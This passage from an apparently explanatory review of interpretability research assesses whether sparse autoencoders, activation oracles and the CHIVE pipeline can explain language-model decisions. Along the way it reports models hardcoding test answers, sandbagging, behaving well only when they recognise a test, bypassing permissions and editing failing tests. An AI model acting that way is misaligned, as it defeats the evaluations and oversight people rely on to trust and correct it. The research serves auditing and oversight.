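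In other cases the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. One model wrote code that gave the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of this evidence. Their dictionary tool also read activations from 50 generic prompts, so it could easily have missed behaviors that appear only in special situations.

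A game about sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on tests) didn't settle whether reading features helps. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigating team didn't use sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later tried existing dictionaries on two of the models, already knowing the answer, and still disagreed about how much the dictionaries would have helped.

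### When a model recognizes a test

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to explaining a choice. When Anthropic gave the model its existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0 percent. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, so it might have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8 percent.

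This is a counterfactual test that removes a feature. It suggests why the model behaved well instead of badly in about 8 percent of cases. In the rest, the model either had other reasons to behave well or still recognized that it was being tested, since the vector only partly suppressed this awareness.

The vector might also contain something related to misbehavior itself. In that case, subtracting it could have caused bad behavior that would never have occurred outside a test. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened but considers it important to check. One way would be to subtract the same vector in conversations the model doesn't take for tests. If the model misbehaves more there too, subtracting the vector affects more than whether the model recognizes a test.

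People who favor starting with features can fairly count this result as support, because it depended on finding how the model represents a concept. But Lindsey's team needed only one concept, chosen for the question it was studying, and a simple steering vector was enough. The DeepMind team notes that sparse autoencoders did not beat plain steering here. The field had hoped they would supply cleaner directions, and the team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

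### Dictionaries against simple baselines

Dictionaries also did worse than expected at detecting properties of a prompt. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they had trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes took little compute and did better than probes built from a sparse autoencoder's latents.

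An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information about the prompt that the activation lacks. A probe on latents can therefore outperform a probe on the activation only if the dictionary makes it less likely to learn a misleading pattern from its training examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a project whose results became more negative as the work went on. Probes on latents didn't consistently beat baselines, even under difficult conditions. But Nguyen and colleagues found that latents made better classifiers for personal information, except when all the data was in English.

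The evidence on steering is more divided. The main finding of *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering models toward chosen concepts, is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the benchmark's ratings on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The ranking may therefore depend on how researchers choose and use the latents.

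Being able to read or steer a concept doesn't show that the concept caused a particular choice, so neither kind of test settles whether features explain decisions. But these comparisons, like the MIB results, weaken the case for building a dictionary before studying a concept researchers have already thought of.

### CHIVE and the causes of ordinary responses

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a test of whether these tools help to explain particular responses. To build it they needed many responses with known causes, so they created CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

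1. **Sample:** run the target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen:** have another model read the responses, flag an unexpected behavior, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. **Investigate:** have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, reruns the target model, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
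4. **Verify:** have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Called with 10 and 2, the function returns

$$\lfloor 10u \rfloor + 2$$

where $u$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1. The result is a whole number from 2 to 11. But in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, claiming for example that the function returns 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

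In other experiments, renaming only `max` cut the error rate from about 87 to about 17 percent, and renaming only `min` cut it to about 7 percent. The error therefore depends mostly on the two names together, much as the toy agent with the AND rule needed both of its conditions. When the parameters were named `upper` and `lower`, the model still made the error 57 percent of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters do lowered the error rate only to 73 percent.

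This explains the mistake well enough to predict when Gemma will make it, but not how the names override the arithmetic inside the model. Gemma often traces the arithmetic correctly before stating the wrong range.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the target model. The cost is low partly because the responses are short and partly because CHIVE looks for large effects. From each investigation, the researchers take up to four claims that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between.

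The gap is sensible with so few runs. For two rates near 50 percent, each measured over 30 runs, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30}+\frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.25$$

or 25 points. An edit with a real effect of 30 points could easily measure 10 or 50. As a further check, the researchers reran the edits and kept the roughly 90 percent of claims that held up.

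### Three tools that did not help

The researchers then asked a predictor agent to estimate the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the transcript of the prompt and the response. In some conditions it could also call one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle, which it could question about any segment of the transcript.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation.
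- A sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active latents, with their labels, at each position the agent chose.

The table gives AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| The predictor used | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| The transcript and an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
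| The transcript and a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| The transcript and a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and with more tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this brought no improvement.

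The tools improved some predictions and worsened others, with little net effect. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor judged the reminder less likely to change Gemma's answer and lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma kept its recommendation.

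In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. But the feature descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Its prediction had been more accurate before it read the descriptions.

The researchers looked more closely at the natural-language autoencoder because its output is the easiest to read. The tools' outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Of the 479 claims whose edit did change the behavior, only 3 (0.6 percent) had descriptions explicitly stating that one caused the other. Checking every token in the transcript raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer clues were common, but they gave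 the predictor almost no information beyond what was already in the transcript.

We should expect this if, as with the toy agents, reading activations reveals which information is present but not the rule that combines it. Karvonen and colleagues consider this explanation and suggest that recovering causes may require access to weights or circuits. They also consider that the connection may be in the activations but current tools fail to reveal it.

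The researchers didn't test attribution graphs, which show connections as well as features, so the result is stronger evidence against lists of features than against the whole bottom-up program. Testing the same claims with these graphs would be a reasonable next step, at least for short prompts.

### Why the tools did better in auditing games

They had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. They think the difference lies in where the cause is. Narrow training on a hidden behavior leaves unusual content in the activations. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, an investigator can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. But the cause of an ordinary response is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, which the investigator can already see but doesn't know is important.

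If this is right, success in auditing games overstates how much these tools would help with naturally occurring decisions. They might still be useful for decisions that depend on beliefs or suspicions the model never writes down.

### How far the negative result extends

The behaviors in CHIVE are mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues point out that more sophisticated behaviors, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations that tools can read more easily. That is possible, but the tools' failure on simple cases is not encouraging.

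The predictors could also only read activations. If they could have patched or steered the target model, they could have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The restriction is fair for the study's question, but it excludes the methods that interpretability researchers trust most for causal claims. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, depended on changing activations.

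Finally, anyone who can run the target model can get the right answer by editing the prompt, without needing a tool to predict it. Companies use interpretability mainly when they can't check the answer this way, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. An evaluation with known answers can only approximate those cases, and the tools might do better on the real ones.

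Anthropic uses such tools in its safety reports, so the result matters for claims the company has already made, such as the claim that a model considered its bypassing of permissions legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed permissions without that belief, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and reporting separately what an investigator could have learned from the transcript alone.

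Supporters could reply that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not for choosing between them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

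This weakens the argument that only an unsupervised search will find unexpected reasons, but four cases are too few to refute it. One of the four was planning a rhyme in advance, which surprised the researchers who first found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That finding was public by March 2025, so the training data of the models that guessed in 2026 may have included it. It is also easier to describe a behavior in a way that reveals its cause after learning what the cause is.

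### Is CHIVE the missing pipeline for decisions?

CHIVE solves several problems that seemed to prevent studying decisions in bulk. It finds behaviors without a person reading transcripts, detects them with a fixed question, and scores explanations with experiments any team could repeat. The researchers ran more than 28,000 investigations of one small model for about $26,000. Running a million would be expensive but no longer unreasonable, costing $1 million to $2 million at $1 to $2 each.

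It also makes the problem easier in ways that matter for agents. The screening step selects behaviors that occur in at least 30 percent of responses, and the prompts are at most 8,000 characters long. Deleting a file once in a thousand long sessions would not qualify. The yes-or-no question also compares a behavior only with its absence. To learn why an agent edited a failing test instead of reporting that it was stuck, an investigator would need a more specific question.

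Like other tests that remove one thing at a time, CHIVE can miss redundant causes. Removing two of them together would reveal their effect, but the researchers filter out edits that change several things at once. Another filter, which requires a concrete cause, removes between a third and two thirds of the claims. More capable models produced fewer behaviors that passed it. The tools still gave no benefit when the researchers dropped all the filters.

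CHIVE's output also differs from a dictionary. Each explanation covers one behavior on one prompt, while a latent can recur across millions of prompts. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations concern behavior, not the computation inside the model. They treat only the measured results of the experiments as correct, not the written explanations.

The CHIVE pipeline finds what a decision depends on, but not how the model makes it. The first is enough for many practical purposes. For example, someone who wants to stop Gemma from misreading the function can rename the parameters without knowing anything about Gemma's layers. CHIVE's main contribution to research on internals is probably its large set of measured results, which is much closer to real use than planted hints are.

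### Training models to predict their own choices

The same data can train a model to predict its own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict, from their own transcripts, whether a given edit would change their behavior. Both improved substantially on new investigations, to within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

The trained models also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training contained no hints. The improvement was uneven. When a user's stated opinion had changed the larger model's answer, the model reported this in only 11 percent of cases after training, up from none before.

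Training the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained models' behavior but misled strong models, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

A model that predicts itself well may have access to its own internal state, or it may only have learned how it tends to behave. To tell which, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and then on identical data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. This suggests that the training taught each model about itself only what another model could learn from the same data.

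*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The observer uses the same weights and activations as the assistant, but its training rewards only accuracy. Some of its training questions were made with CHIVE's method. The table shows average AUROC on five tests of whether the assistant had lied, cheated, given in to a user's opinion or been swayed by its own values.

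| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internal state. But an outside model that just read the transcript scored 0.828, much higher than both. The two larger models may have been poor monitors for some other reason, so the comparison is less convincing than the gap suggests.

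CHIVE-style questions probably contributed little to the observer's best score, 0.904. The observer reached that score after an earlier stage of training, and the questions came in a later stage that taught it to reason before answering. With reasoning, it scored 0.823, about the same as a larger model reading the transcript.

The study covers one model, and its test for cheating on code has only 40 examples. It scores only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't measure whether the observer can correctly explain a choice in its own words. If the observer draws on the assistant's internal state, that state contains useful information about the assistant's choices that outside tools fail to extract. But no person reads a feature in this process, and the researchers acknowledge that the observer may only be modeling the assistant's behavior.
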